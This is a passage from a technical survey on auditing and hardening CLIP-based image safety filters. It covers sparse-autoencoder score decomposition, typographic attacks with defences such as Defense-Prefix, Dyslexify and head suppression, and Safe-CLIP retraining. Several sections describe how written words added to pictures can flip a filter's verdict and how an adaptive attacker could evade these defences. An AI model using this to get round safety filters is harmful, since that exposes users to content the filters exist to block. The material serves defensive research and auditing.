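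An auditor can at least add the terms in the filter's written policy to SpLiCE's vocabulary. When Bhalla and colleagues added the names of ImageNet's classes, many of them animal species, SpLiCE's accuracy on that dataset rose considerably. Short phrases are still poor at expressing rules about relationships, such as whether a person in the picture is threatening somebody or acting in a play.

### The audit equation

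Once an embedding is a sum, a filter's score is a sum too. Let c be a concept vector of length 1. Its similarity to the picture is c · x / |x|, and substituting the sum for x gives:

score = (f₁ c·n₁ + f₂ c·n₂ + … + fₘ c·nₘ + c·b + c·e) / |x|

A feature's contribution depends on its strength in the picture, fⱼ, and on how closely its direction agrees with the forbidden concept, c·nⱼ. The equation is exact for any decomposition of the final embedding because e includes whatever the features miss. A bad decomposition leaves more of the score in the error term.

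The difference between the two concept vectors replaces c for Q16 and Espresso, and the weights w replace it for a linear probe. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses nearly the same equation to build classifiers, but discards the error and trains the classifier on the rebuilt embedding, so concepts account for all of the classifier's input. Average accuracy on 11 tasks was 86.97 percent, compared with 87.38 percent for an ordinary linear probe. A filter designer could accept a similar loss of accuracy in return for verdicts that concepts fully explain, though none of the tasks concerned safety.

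To see why the error matters, suppose a weapons filter blocks any picture that scores above 0.29, and one picture's embedding has a length of 2.5.

| Part of the embedding | Contribution before division | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature "knife" | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Feature "metal" | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| Feature "dark scene" | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Offset b | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Reconstruction error e | 0.05 | 0.020 |
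| Total | 0.75 | 0.300 |

The filter blocks the picture with a score of 0.30. Without the error term, the score would be 0.70/2.5 = 0.28, and the picture would pass. The largest contribution has a sensible name, but the unexplained part changes the verdict. An auditor could calculate how often this happens over a large sample, and that share would be a better measure of a decomposition's usefulness than its average reconstruction error.

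The example also has a "dark scene" feature, which the policy presumably doesn't mention. It contributes 0.08, half as much as the knife. Removing a feature also changes the length of the embedding, so the picture's score in daylight would not simply be 0.08 lower, at 0.22. If "dark scene" has a strength of 1.5 and is at right angles to the rest, removing it reduces the squared length from 6.25 to 4, and the length from 2.5 to 2. The new score is 0.55/2 = 0.275.

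A ranking of contributions alone would also miss dilution. An unrelated feature of strength 1.5, at right angles to everything else, would lower this picture's score to 0.257 while contributing nothing to the numerator. To find such features, an auditor can divide up the length as well:

|x|² = f₁ n₁·x + f₂ n₂·x + … + fₘ nₘ·x + b·x + e·x

Together, the two equations can help show why a filter catches a photographed nude but misses a painted one. If the nudity features contribute less for the painting, that suggests a problem in the encoder. If they contribute the same amount but the painting's embedding is longer, that suggests the painted style is diluting their effect. A large negative contribution from the style feature suggests a problem in how a linear probe was trained. For a filter with a nonlinear last step, such as MultiHeaded, the auditor has to change features and recalculate the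 score.

### Features from earlier layers

The equation works because the score is calculated directly from the final embedding, as a dot product divided by a length. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on earlier layers, where features may be easier to separate or to locate within the picture. The attention heads and feed-forward networks between those layers and the embedding may strengthen, combine or ignore these features, so the score is not a simple sum of their strengths. To measure a feature's effect on the score, an auditor has to change the feature, run the rest of the encoder and compute the new score.

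Joseph and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, using its probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary instead of a filter's score. They set each feature to a very high strength throughout the picture and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards a few words. In one of the last layers, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (about 11 percent) met their threshold. By their formula, a feature that spread the probability evenly over more than about ten words would fail. They suggest that some of the other features may not affect the output, may work only in combination, or may stand for something the vocabulary has no word for. A feature in an earlier layer that responds strongly to weapons may therefore have little influence on the filter, and only a test of this kind would show that.

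### Carrying out an audit

No published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder to a deployed image safety filter based on embeddings. An auditor would have to assemble the method from parts that researchers have tested elsewhere.

The closest precedent is a test by Zaigrajew and colleagues, who trained a single-layer gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs and compared its predictions with the strengths of named features. "Bearded" was associated with a male classification, "blonde" with a female one, and "glasses" slightly with a male one. When they increased each feature in individual examples and converted the result back into an embedding, the classifier's probabilities moved in the expected directions. The classifier's F1 score of about 0.99 would not have revealed any of these associations.

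Other related work concerns text. *AEIOU* (2024) finds directions for unsafe content in the attention heads of a generator's text encoder and uses them to detect unsafe prompts. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same tool to detecting machine-written text.

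An audit of an image filter could begin by decomposing a large sample of pictures into features and ranking the features by their contribution to each score. Pictures near the threshold and known mistakes would be the most informative. To find what false alarms have in common, the auditor could borrow Joseph and colleagues' rule for selecting features, and keep those whose average strength is higher by some margin in harmless pictures that the filter blocks than in harmless pictures that it passes. With 6,144 features, a test with a 1 percent false positive rate would pick out about 61 by chance, so the auditor needs a second sample to confirm the differences.

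The auditor then compares the features that contribute most to the score with the written policy. If a feature for something the policy doesn't forbid, such as darkness, contributes a lot, it may be causing false alarms. If no feature for a forbidden category contributes much, the filter may not cover that category at all, just as the Stable Diffusion checker doesn't cover violence. *SAFER* automates part of this comparison by having GPT-4o rate how relevant each candidate feature is to safety and keeping only those with the top rating.

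A dictionary learned without labels may have no feature that matches a policy term. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by tying some features to concepts that the user names. One model judges whether the concept is present, and another marks where. The remaining features are free to capture everything else. An auditor could supply the categories in a policy, but a trained feature for "weapon" would show only that the encoder holds information about weapons. The auditor would still have to measure the feature's contribution to the score to learn whether the filter uses that information.

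Removing or adding a feature directly tests its effect on a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues removed the concept of glasses from SpLiCE's reconstructed embeddings of celebrity photographs. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Their classifier received only the reconstructed embeddings, which leave out any information in the reconstruction error. A real filter does have that information, so it might still detect a concept after an auditor removes every feature named for it.

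An edited embedding may also be one that no real picture would produce. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that need testing, and the natural test for a filter is a set of new pictures. If the audit suggests that darkness raises the score, the auditor can photograph a knife and an empty street, each at noon and at night. The night pictures should score higher in both cases. If they don't, either the feature has the wrong label or the effect exists only in edited embeddings.

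## Experiments with written text placed in images

CLIP responds to the writing in a picture as well as to the objects. In a typographic attack, someone adds words to a picture, which moves its embedding towards the meaning of those words, so that a classifier labels the picture with the word instead of the object. Researchers have traced this weakness to particular features and attention heads inside CLIP and have tried to repair it there. Their experiments test whether understanding a model's internal parts helps make it harder to fool.

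### Why CLIP learns to read

CLIP probably learns to read as a side effect of its training, which rewards the encoders for matching each picture with its own caption. On the web, pictures and their captions often share words, such as the name on a shop sign or the brand on a bottle. An image encoder that recognises the letters can match such pairs more reliably, especially when other captions in the batch describe similar objects. *Less is More* (2023) removed or blurred the text in CLIP's training pictures and found that the resulting models were more robust, which fits this explanation.

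*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with suggesting attacks that use written words. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that activating it could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder also describes an apple that the model recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note in the picture.

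In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau tried to separate visual from written concepts with a learned linear transformation of CLIP's output. Azuma and Matsui later tested this transformation in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023). It raised accuracy on photographs with misleading labels from 46.8 to 63.6 percent but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 61.6 to 49.5 percent, so it also removed a good deal of information unrelated to reading text.

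### How a word can outweigh an object

Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to the word "pizza", and the two simply add up, as in the toy model of dilution:

x = a d + b p

Here d and p are the directions for "dog" and "pizza", which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The picture's similarities to "dog" and "pizza" are a/|x| and b/|x|, so the classifier outputs "pizza" whenever b is larger than a, no matter how clearly the picture shows the dog.

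Misleading text written on an image often causes a model to misclassify it. When Azuma and Matsui wrote the name of a wrong class on pictures from ten standard datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.6 to 34.6 percent. Newer models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percent.

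The effect of a written word on a safety filter would depend on the filter's decision rule. The Stable Diffusion filter has fixed thresholds and no acceptable concepts, so a word unrelated to its forbidden concepts can only lower the picture's similarity to them. Q16 and Espresso compare the picture's similarity to an unacceptable concept with its similarity to an acceptable one, so a word can also raise the second similarity. If a picture contains 1.0 of the unacceptable concept and 0.6 of the acceptable one, a word that adds 0.5 to the acceptable concept reverses the verdict. The effect on a linear probe depends on its training data. If most training pictures with writing were harmless posters and screenshots, any writing may shift the probe's output towards "safe".

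### A learned prefix

Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui's own method, changes the phrases that CLIP compares with pictures and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They insert one artificial token before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [token] dog". They then adjust the token's vector until the phrase matches pictures of dogs but not pictures of the word "dog".

Training uses pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and a copy with a wrong class name written on it. It minimises:

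L = L_defence + 3 L_identity

L_defence is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying the copy when every class name has the prefix. L_identity penalises any change the prefix makes to the probabilities that CLIP assigns to the original image. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.6 percent to 55.4 percent without L_identity, but only to 60.9 percent with it.

The prefix raised accuracy from 34.6 to 44.2 percent on the synthetic attacks and from 46.8 to 64.5 percent on three sets of real photographs. It also helped an object detector built on CLIP, without further training, raising the detector's score on pictures with misleading text from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on the original pictures. A system built on CLIP can evidently have the same weakness, even when its developers have trained the image encoder further.

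A filter that stores phrases, such as Stable Diffusion's or Espresso's, could adopt the prefix by recalculating its concept vectors and resetting any thresholds. But the picture's embedding would still include the writing, which could dilute the forbidden content. Q16 and linear probes store no phrases, so they cannot use the prefix.

### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Joseph and colleagues wrote misleading words on pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and looked for sparse autoencoder features in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder that were much stronger with the words than without them. They added any features that pointed in a similar direction, for a total of 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1 percent. Setting these features to zero reduced ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

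The experiments tested the method on three collections of photographs showing everyday objects labelled with misleading words, many of which are written on sticky notes. RTA-100, assembled by Azuma and Matsui, has 1,000 pictures. PAINT has 110, and Disentangling, from a 2022 study, has fewer than 200.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
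| Feature suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The prefix and feature suppression work well together, probably because the prefix changes the text embeddings and suppression changes the image embeddings. On Disentangling, combining them did clearly better than either method alone.

### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where written words enter the embedding. After each layer of CLIP's image encoder, they trained one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the written word, using only the summary position. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for words stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99 percent in every model. The attention heads added the information about the written word, and the feed-forward networks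 tended to reduce it.

To find the responsible heads, they added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. They then scored each head by:

T = attention to the patches with text / attention to all patches

The method switched off one head at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept it off if accuracy on attacked pictures improved. It stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1 point or when ten heads in a row failed to help. A head that is switched off no longer writes anything to the summary position. Across five models, the method removed between 4.5 and 10.1 percent of the heads.

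Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100 and by 9 to 31 points on Disentangling, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than 1 point. Hufe and colleagues also left the heads on and varied how much of their attention went to the patches. The written word's influence rose and fell with that attention, which is good evidence that it acts through these heads.

Dyslexify did not consistently beat the learned prefix. Hufe and colleagues compared the two on only one model, where Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0 percent against 62.2 percent) but much lower on Disentangling (60.6 percent against 82.8 percent).

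### A separate dictionary for each head

A head can attend to a patch of text without passing on the word. It might copy the colour of the sign, for example. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, published in November, therefore tried to measure what each head passes on. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on each attention layer in the last fifth of the encoder. With hᵢ as the output of head i, and H heads in the layer, it computes:

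f = TopK([W₁h₁, W₂h₂, …, W_H h_H] + a)

ô = Df + c

Here TopK keeps 128 features, and training brings ô close to the layer's real output. Each Wᵢ receives the output of only one head, so every feature belongs to one head. In a shared dictionary of the same size, features drew on many heads, and the largest contributor to a feature typically supplied only 10 to 14 percent of it. Separating the heads increases the relative reconstruction error by 17 to 23 percent.

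Liu and colleagues then give each head two scores. One is Clarity, which Qin and colleagues also used and which measures how similar a feature's pictures are to each other. Clarity is high for a feature that groups pictures of cats, but low for a feature for writing, which may group a book cover, a bottle and a watermarked landscape. Calculating it requires no labels or added text.

The other, the text attribution score, uses pictures with words added in a known place. For each patch t, let aₜ be the attention it receives and gₜ the strength with which its content supports the feature. If ḡ is the attention-weighted sum of all the gₜ, the patch's attribution is:

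aₜ(gₜ − ḡ)

A positive value means that more attention to this patch would strengthen the feature. The score compares the average positive attribution of the text patches, A_text, with that of the other patches, A_rest:

score = A_text / (A_text + A_rest)

If A_text is 0.06 and A_rest is 0.02, the score is 0.75. A head's score is the average over its features, and Liu and colleagues select the heads whose scores stand out from others in the same layer. Without changing CLIP's weights, they make the summary position attend only to itself in these heads, so that no information from the patches reaches it through these heads.

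These are the average accuracies over five CLIP models. The last column uses ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added signs, speech balloons and other writing.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
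| Liu et al., Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Liu et al., text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues switched off the heads they had chosen using Clarity, accuracy on attacked pictures rose by 12.8 to 23.3 points. When they switched off the same number of heads at random, twenty times per model, average accuracy fell in three of the five models and rose by at most 7.9 points in the other two.

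The lead over rival methods is less certain. The new method's Disentangling percentages are consistent with a set of 160 pictures, while those for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are consistent with a set of 180. If the new method failed on all 20 extra pictures, its score would fall from 75.8 to 67.4 percent, about level with Defense-Prefix. Dyslexify's original results, 68.5 percent on RTA-100 and 72.2 percent on PAINT, are also higher than those in the table, though Liu and colleagues note that the original results come from a different test procedure.

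The dictionaries' contribution is also doubtful. In two of the models, Liu and colleagues switched off the heads one at a time, measured the effects, and checked how well different scores predicted their ranking. Text attribution with the separate dictionaries had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.35 with the measured effects. A similar gradient calculation without any dictionary did slightly better, at 0.65 and 0.40. The separate dictionaries were useful mainly for Clarity, which reached 0.71 and 0.40 with them but only 0.49 and 0.12 with a shared dictionary. An operator willing to add words to some test pictures can therefore find the reading heads without learning any features.

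Clarity's correlations fell to 0.17 and zero when each scoring picture contained one of the same five words, because pictures with the same word had similar CLIP embeddings. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without text, avoided the problem.

### The disagreement over feature suppression

Joseph and colleagues describe their feature suppression as state of the art. Liu and colleagues judge it comparable to Defense-Prefix and suggest that such methods can improve only so far unless researchers also identify the responsible attention heads.

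The results of Joseph and colleagues support calling their method "comparable" to Defense-Prefix. Used alone, it beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by 1 percentage point, or about one picture, and did worse on the other two datasets. The stronger claim is true only of the two methods combined, which had the best or equal best result on all three.

The supposed ceiling has much less support. Liu and colleagues did not run the method, citing limited code availability, although Joseph and colleagues say they released both their code and their trained autoencoders. The two studies used different CLIP models, and Joseph and colleagues tried this defence in only one layer of one model.

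The published percentages are not enough to compare feature suppression with head suppression. Azuma and Matsui, and separately Joseph and colleagues, tested a ViT-B/32 CLIP model, but without any defence it scored 47 percent on RTA-100 in one study and 66 percent in the other. The weights or test procedures must have differed, and the gap is larger than the gain from either defence. A fair comparison would run both defences on the same model and pictures.

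### Missing tests on safety filters

All these experiments measure whether a model recognises an object. No published experiment seems to have put misleading words on forbidden pictures and measured how many then pass a CLIP-based safety filter. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) is motivated by CLIP-based detection of hateful content, but all its experiments use ImageNet. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) shows that added text can reverse a vision-language model's verdict on whether a picture is AI-generated, which is a different task. In *Not Just Text* (2024), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues used words in an input picture to steer an image generator, so they tested the generator's response to writing rather than a filter's.

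The closest substitute for an experiment on a safety filter is one on a medical model. Hufe and colleagues wrote misleading diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions and gave them to a CLIP model specialised in melanoma. On one collection, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and switching off the reading heads raised it to 81.4 percent. As with a filter, the model's decisions have serious consequences, and the added text can name the harmless answer.

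Even so, 70.8 percent on RTA-100 is not a reliable estimate of a filter's resistance to bypass. In the object tests, the misleading word is usually one of the answers the classifier can give. A threshold filter has no such answer to give, so the tests may exaggerate its weakness. They may also understate it, because they average over words chosen in advance, while an attacker needs only one word that works.

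A direct test would show the filter four versions of each forbidden picture: unchanged, with harmless words added, with scrambled letters added, and with a blank patch of the same size. The blank patch would show the effect of covering part of the picture, and the scrambled letters would separate the effect of having any writing in the picture from the effect of what the words mean. The test should also include harmless pictures with forbidden words added, since typographic attacks can cause false alarms too.

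The repair may help less in the vision-language models that large companies now use for moderation. These models usually receive information from every patch, so written text can still influence them when only the summary position is protected. Liu and colleagues switched off the outputs of selected heads entirely in three such models. On the easiest questions about attacked pictures, Gemma 3 12B rose from 49.9 to 52.3 percent and Qwen3-VL 8B from 74.1 to 75.8 percent, while InternVL3.5 8B hardly changed. For Gemma, switching off random heads worked about as well, except on the hardest questions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper from the same University of Virginia group, reports "substantial gains" on this benchmark, but the November results show much smaller ones.

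### When the words are the harm

A filter that ignores writing cannot detect a slur on a sign. Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls only slightly when a model reads less well, because recognising an ImageNet object rarely requires reading. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested reading separately, by asking CLIP to choose the word shown in a picture from a short list. After they switched off the reading heads, accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent in the smallest model and from 74.8 to 54.5 percent in the largest. They advise against using the altered models where reading is useful. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss in reading accuracy.

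Existing filters do badly on harmful words in images. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators for pictures containing written insults, slurs or sexual terms. Depending on the generator, MultiHeaded flagged 6 to 16 percent of the results and the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 27 to 46 percent. Kumar and colleagues attribute the Stable Diffusion filter's partial success to CLIP's ability to connect pictures with text. If so, suppressing that ability would probably make the filter miss more of these pictures. But the comparison has no control images with harmless words in the same scenes, so something other than the harmful words may have caused some of the flags.

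Software that extracts the words and passes them to a text classifier did better, detecting 50 to 91 percent. It did worst on images from SDXL, which draws letters less reliably. The text classifier can miss a misspelt insult that a person would easily recognise.

Extracting the text offers another defence against misleading words. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find writing and blurred it before giving the picture to CLIP. This beat Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet pictures in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. Blurring requires an extra step for every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are switched off. For a filter, the extra step may be worthwhile, because the operator can send the extracted words to a text classifier and the blurred picture to the image filter. The operator can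 do this without knowing how CLIP works internally.

The filter still fails when a meme's picture and words are harmful only in combination. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls such memes multimodal hate. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) explains that test collections include harmless near-copies of them, some with a different picture and some with different words. If an encoder ignored the words completely, a harmful meme and a harmless copy with different words would have the same embedding, so a filter would give both the same verdict and be wrong about one.

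Reading the words is not enough either. Suppose a linear score simply adds a contribution from the picture, p, and one from the words, q. Two pictures and two captions make four memes, of which two are hateful:

p₁ + q₁ > t and p₂ + q₂ > t (hateful)

p₁ + q₂ ≤ t and p₂ + q₁ ≤ t (harmless)

Adding the two conditions in the first line makes p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂ greater than 2t, while the second line makes the same sum at most 2t, so no choice of contributions satisfies both lines. A classifier therefore needs some way to represent the combination of picture and text. *Hate-CLIPper* does this by merging CLIP's picture and text features before classifying them.

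Hateful memes are difficult for models to detect. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) lists accuracies of about 52 percent for models that use only the picture, 59 percent for one that uses only the words, and 85 percent for people. In *Memes in the Wild* (2021), a linear probe on CLIP embeddings of whole memes had an F1 of 0.56 to 0.57, while a text model given the words scored 0.32 to 0.41. CLIP's ability to read text in images may have contributed to the difference, but the study did not measure that effect separately. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the embeddings in CLIP-based systems were not sensitive enough to the small differences that make a meme hateful.

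### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the studies of these four defences reports an adaptive attack. Hufe and colleagues say that one is "not feasible" because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients to choose the text. But an attacker could still vary the wording, size and position by trial and error. They also warn that someone could craft images to increase the attention of the reading heads. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which subtracts the directions that text adds to CLIP's activity, used three layouts, including text around the border and many small words. This makes the test broader, but an adaptive attacker would search for the layout that the defence handles worst.

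Liu and colleagues are more open about this gap. They expect their defence to work when the wording or font changes, because scrambled letters and real words produced almost the same ranking of heads in one model and similar rankings in another. They do not claim protection against heavily distorted or very faint text, or against attacks that work through heads they left active. They also list handwriting as untested, which is odd because two of their test sets consist of objects with words written on sticky notes.

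Liu and colleagues also propose a version that switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. With text attribution, this reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 0.4 to 0.3 points, but accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 70.8 to 69.4 percent. They call this version adaptive because it responds to each picture, but they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence. An attacker with access to the model could look for writing that changes the verdict while keeping every selected head just below its cut-off. The same attacker could also perturb the pixels instead of adding writing, which none of these defences was designed to prevent.

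## Experiments that use features to change the encoder or classifier

Switching off CLIP's reading heads is one way to use knowledge of a model's internal parts to repair it. Researchers have made similar edits to remove other shortcuts and suppress unsafe concepts, and they have used learned features to guide retraining. The clearest success so far has been with photographs of birds.

### Removing a background shortcut

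The Waterbirds test contains images of land birds and water birds, each against both land and water backgrounds. CLIP classifies the bird partly by its background, so it often misclassifies a water bird on land. Worst-group accuracy measures this weakness as the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it classifies worst.

Gentile and colleagues used SITH, which names the directions that CLIP's attention heads can write into an embedding. A language model rated each direction in the last four layers from 1 to 5 for how closely its concepts related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the strength of every direction scoring 3 or more to zero. Without any training, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 percent and overall accuracy from 73.5 to 82.7 percent. Removing the same number of random directions reduced worst-group accuracy to 45.1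 percent, so the choice of directions mattered. An older method that removes whole heads reached 68.0 percent, which suggests that most of the gain comes from finding the right heads.

The researchers already knew which shortcut they were looking for. An auditor who had found that a weapons filter relied on dark scenes could try the same edit on its encoder, but would not have learned from SITH that darkness was the problem.

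### The same edit on unsafe concepts

Gentile and colleagues also tried to make CLIP less sensitive to unsafe content. The language model rated how closely each direction related to seven categories, including violence and sexual content. They removed directions that scored 4 or 5 and set the strength of those that scored 3 to −1, which reverses their effect. This is odd because it pushes the embedding away from moderately related concepts but only removes closely related ones.

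The test used ViSU, a dataset that pairs each unsafe picture and caption with a safe picture and caption of a supposedly similar scene. The model receives an unsafe caption and ranks a pool of safe and unsafe pictures by similarity. The attempt succeeds if the caption's safe partner is among the top ten. The same test runs in the other direction, from an unsafe picture to captions. This measure is called recall at 10, and higher is better:

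| Model | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query | Safe text query | Safe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 29.3% | 38.9% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| OpenCLIP after the SITH edit | 29.5% | 40.4% | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 46.3% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 73.9% |

On about 5,000 test queries, the edit yields roughly 10 more successes for unsafe text and 75 more for unsafe images. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats Safe-CLIP, a retrained model, on safe queries. But the unedited model, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), also beats Safe-CLIP on those queries, so that advantage can't be attributed to the edit.

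Safe-CLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP rather than OpenCLIP, so the table does not show how much its training helped. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) compares the model with the original CLIP. Training raised recall at 10 from 24.8 to 46.9 percent for unsafe text queries and from 32.9 to 62.9 percent for unsafe images. These gains are far larger than SITH's.

Recall at 10 can be high even when the first result is unsafe, because it only measures whether the safe partner appears in the top ten. Safe-CLIP ranked the safe partner first for only 8.0 percent of unsafe text queries and 19.1 percent of unsafe image queries. Recall at 10 also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise unsafe content, which a filter must do.

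### Why one edit worked and the other barely did

SITH edits only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption keeps its original embedding. To see the effect, suppose the first of two numbers represents the scene and the second the unsafe content. The unsafe caption and unsafe picture are both (1, 1), and their safe partners are both (1, 0). The table gives the similarities as the edit removes more of the unsafe content from the picture:

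| Unsafe picture after the edit | Unsafe caption to unsafe picture | Unsafe caption to safe picture | Unsafe picture to unsafe caption | Unsafe picture to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When the query is an unsafe picture, the safe caption scores higher than the unsafe one once the edit has removed about 59 percent of the unsafe content, but for an unsafe caption, even complete removal only makes the safe and unsafe pictures tie. This difference fits the larger gain for image queries. However, a tie should still bring many safe pictures into the top ten, so the gain of 0.2 points for caption queries suggests that most of the unsafe content remained in the picture embeddings.

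Unsafe content could have remained for several reasons. The edit changes only attention heads in the last four layers, so unsafe content can still reach the embedding from earlier layers or through the feed-forward networks. The language model may also have missed relevant directions, or a direction may mix unsafe content with something harmless. Unlike the Waterbirds experiment, this one has no comparison with random edits to help separate these explanations.

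The bird test was also easier to pass, because the edit only had to weaken the background enough for the bird to determine the answer. In the ViSU test, the safe and unsafe items share much of the same scene, so a little remaining unsafe content can determine the ranking. Safe-CLIP also had an advantage in the ViSU test, because it was trained to produce the match that the test measures.

### Retraining CLIP to ignore unsafe content

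To build ViSU, Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to rewrite ordinary photo captions as unsafe ones in 20 categories. They then used an image generator to make pictures from the unsafe captions. This gave them 165,000 sets, each containing a safe picture v, its caption t, an unsafe picture v\* and its caption t\*.

They then fine-tuned both encoders. If V and T are the new image and text encoders, and V₀ and T₀ are frozen copies of the originals, training aims for:

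V(v\*) ≈ V₀(v) and T(t\*) ≈ T₀(t)

V(v) ≈ V₀(v) and T(t) ≈ T₀(t)

The first line moves unsafe items to where their safe partners used to be, and the second keeps safe items in place. Other terms match pictures with captions, as in CLIP's original training.

On real pictures from a nudity dataset, mixed with 10,000 other pictures, the share of unsafe text queries whose top result was an unsafe picture fell from 57.1 to 8.4 percent. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) retrained Safe-CLIP and ran a similar test, measuring 99.6 percent for ordinary CLIP and 43.1 percent for Safe-CLIP. Both studies found a large fall, but the remaining rate depends on the set-up.

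Safe-CLIP also became much worse at ordinary tasks. Yousaf and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy across 11 datasets averaged 74.3 percent for CLIP and 52.2 percent for Safe-CLIP. They attribute the drop to the fixed pairs of unsafe and safe captions used in training. For example, a caption about a gun was paired with one about a cake. Training pulled the two together and pushed the unsafe caption away from other pictures in the batch, some of which may have been better matches.

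Their own method, SafeR-CLIP, instead looks for the safe caption t̂ that is closest to the unsafe one. For each unsafe picture, one part of the training minimises:

log(1 + exp(cos(V(v\*), T₀(t\*)) − cos(V(v\*), T₀(t̂))))

This penalty falls as the picture moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the chosen safe one. Other safe captions no longer count as wrong answers. Training begins with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder pairs later.

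SafeR-CLIP averaged 60.2 percent on the 11 datasets, 8 points above Safe-CLIP but 14.1 points below CLIP. A version of CLIP that Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned only on ViSU's safe pairs scored 67.3 percent, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's loss may come from training on this narrow dataset rather than from redirecting unsafe content.

They also built a test set of 1,000 better-matched pairs. SafeR-CLIP ranked the safe picture first for 79.5 percent of unsafe captions on this set, compared with 27.9 percent on ViSU. Poor pairing in ViSU probably explains part of that gap, and it may also have hidden some of the effect of SITH's edit.

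### Why a filter needs to see unsafe content

Safe-CLIP's training moves the embeddings of unsafe pictures towards those of safe ones, which is the wrong goal for a filter. If it succeeded perfectly, an unsafe picture and its safe partner would have the same embedding, and no embedding-based filter could tell them apart.

Real training stops well short of that, so a new linear probe might still find a difference. Neither *Safe-CLIP* nor *SafeR-CLIP* reports such a probe among its main experiments. The nearest evidence comes from the vision-language model LLaVA. When Poppi and colleagues connected it to Safe-CLIP's image encoder without further training, the share of unsafe descriptions it produced for pictures from the nudity dataset fell from 62.6 to 26.7 percent. Yousaf and colleagues found a fall from 75.5 to 25.4 percent with SafeR-CLIP. Both groups count this as a safety gain, which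 it is for a captioning tool, but a moderator who relied on the descriptions would miss far more unsafe pictures.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) also objects that unlearning limits a model's ability to tell safe from unsafe content. It proposes placing the two in different regions of a curved embedding space, so that the model can classify unsafe content as well as redirect it. Yousaf and colleagues reply that such spaces are currently incompatible with downstream applications. It would be simpler to use the altered text encoder in the generator or search engine and keep an ordinary image encoder for the filter.

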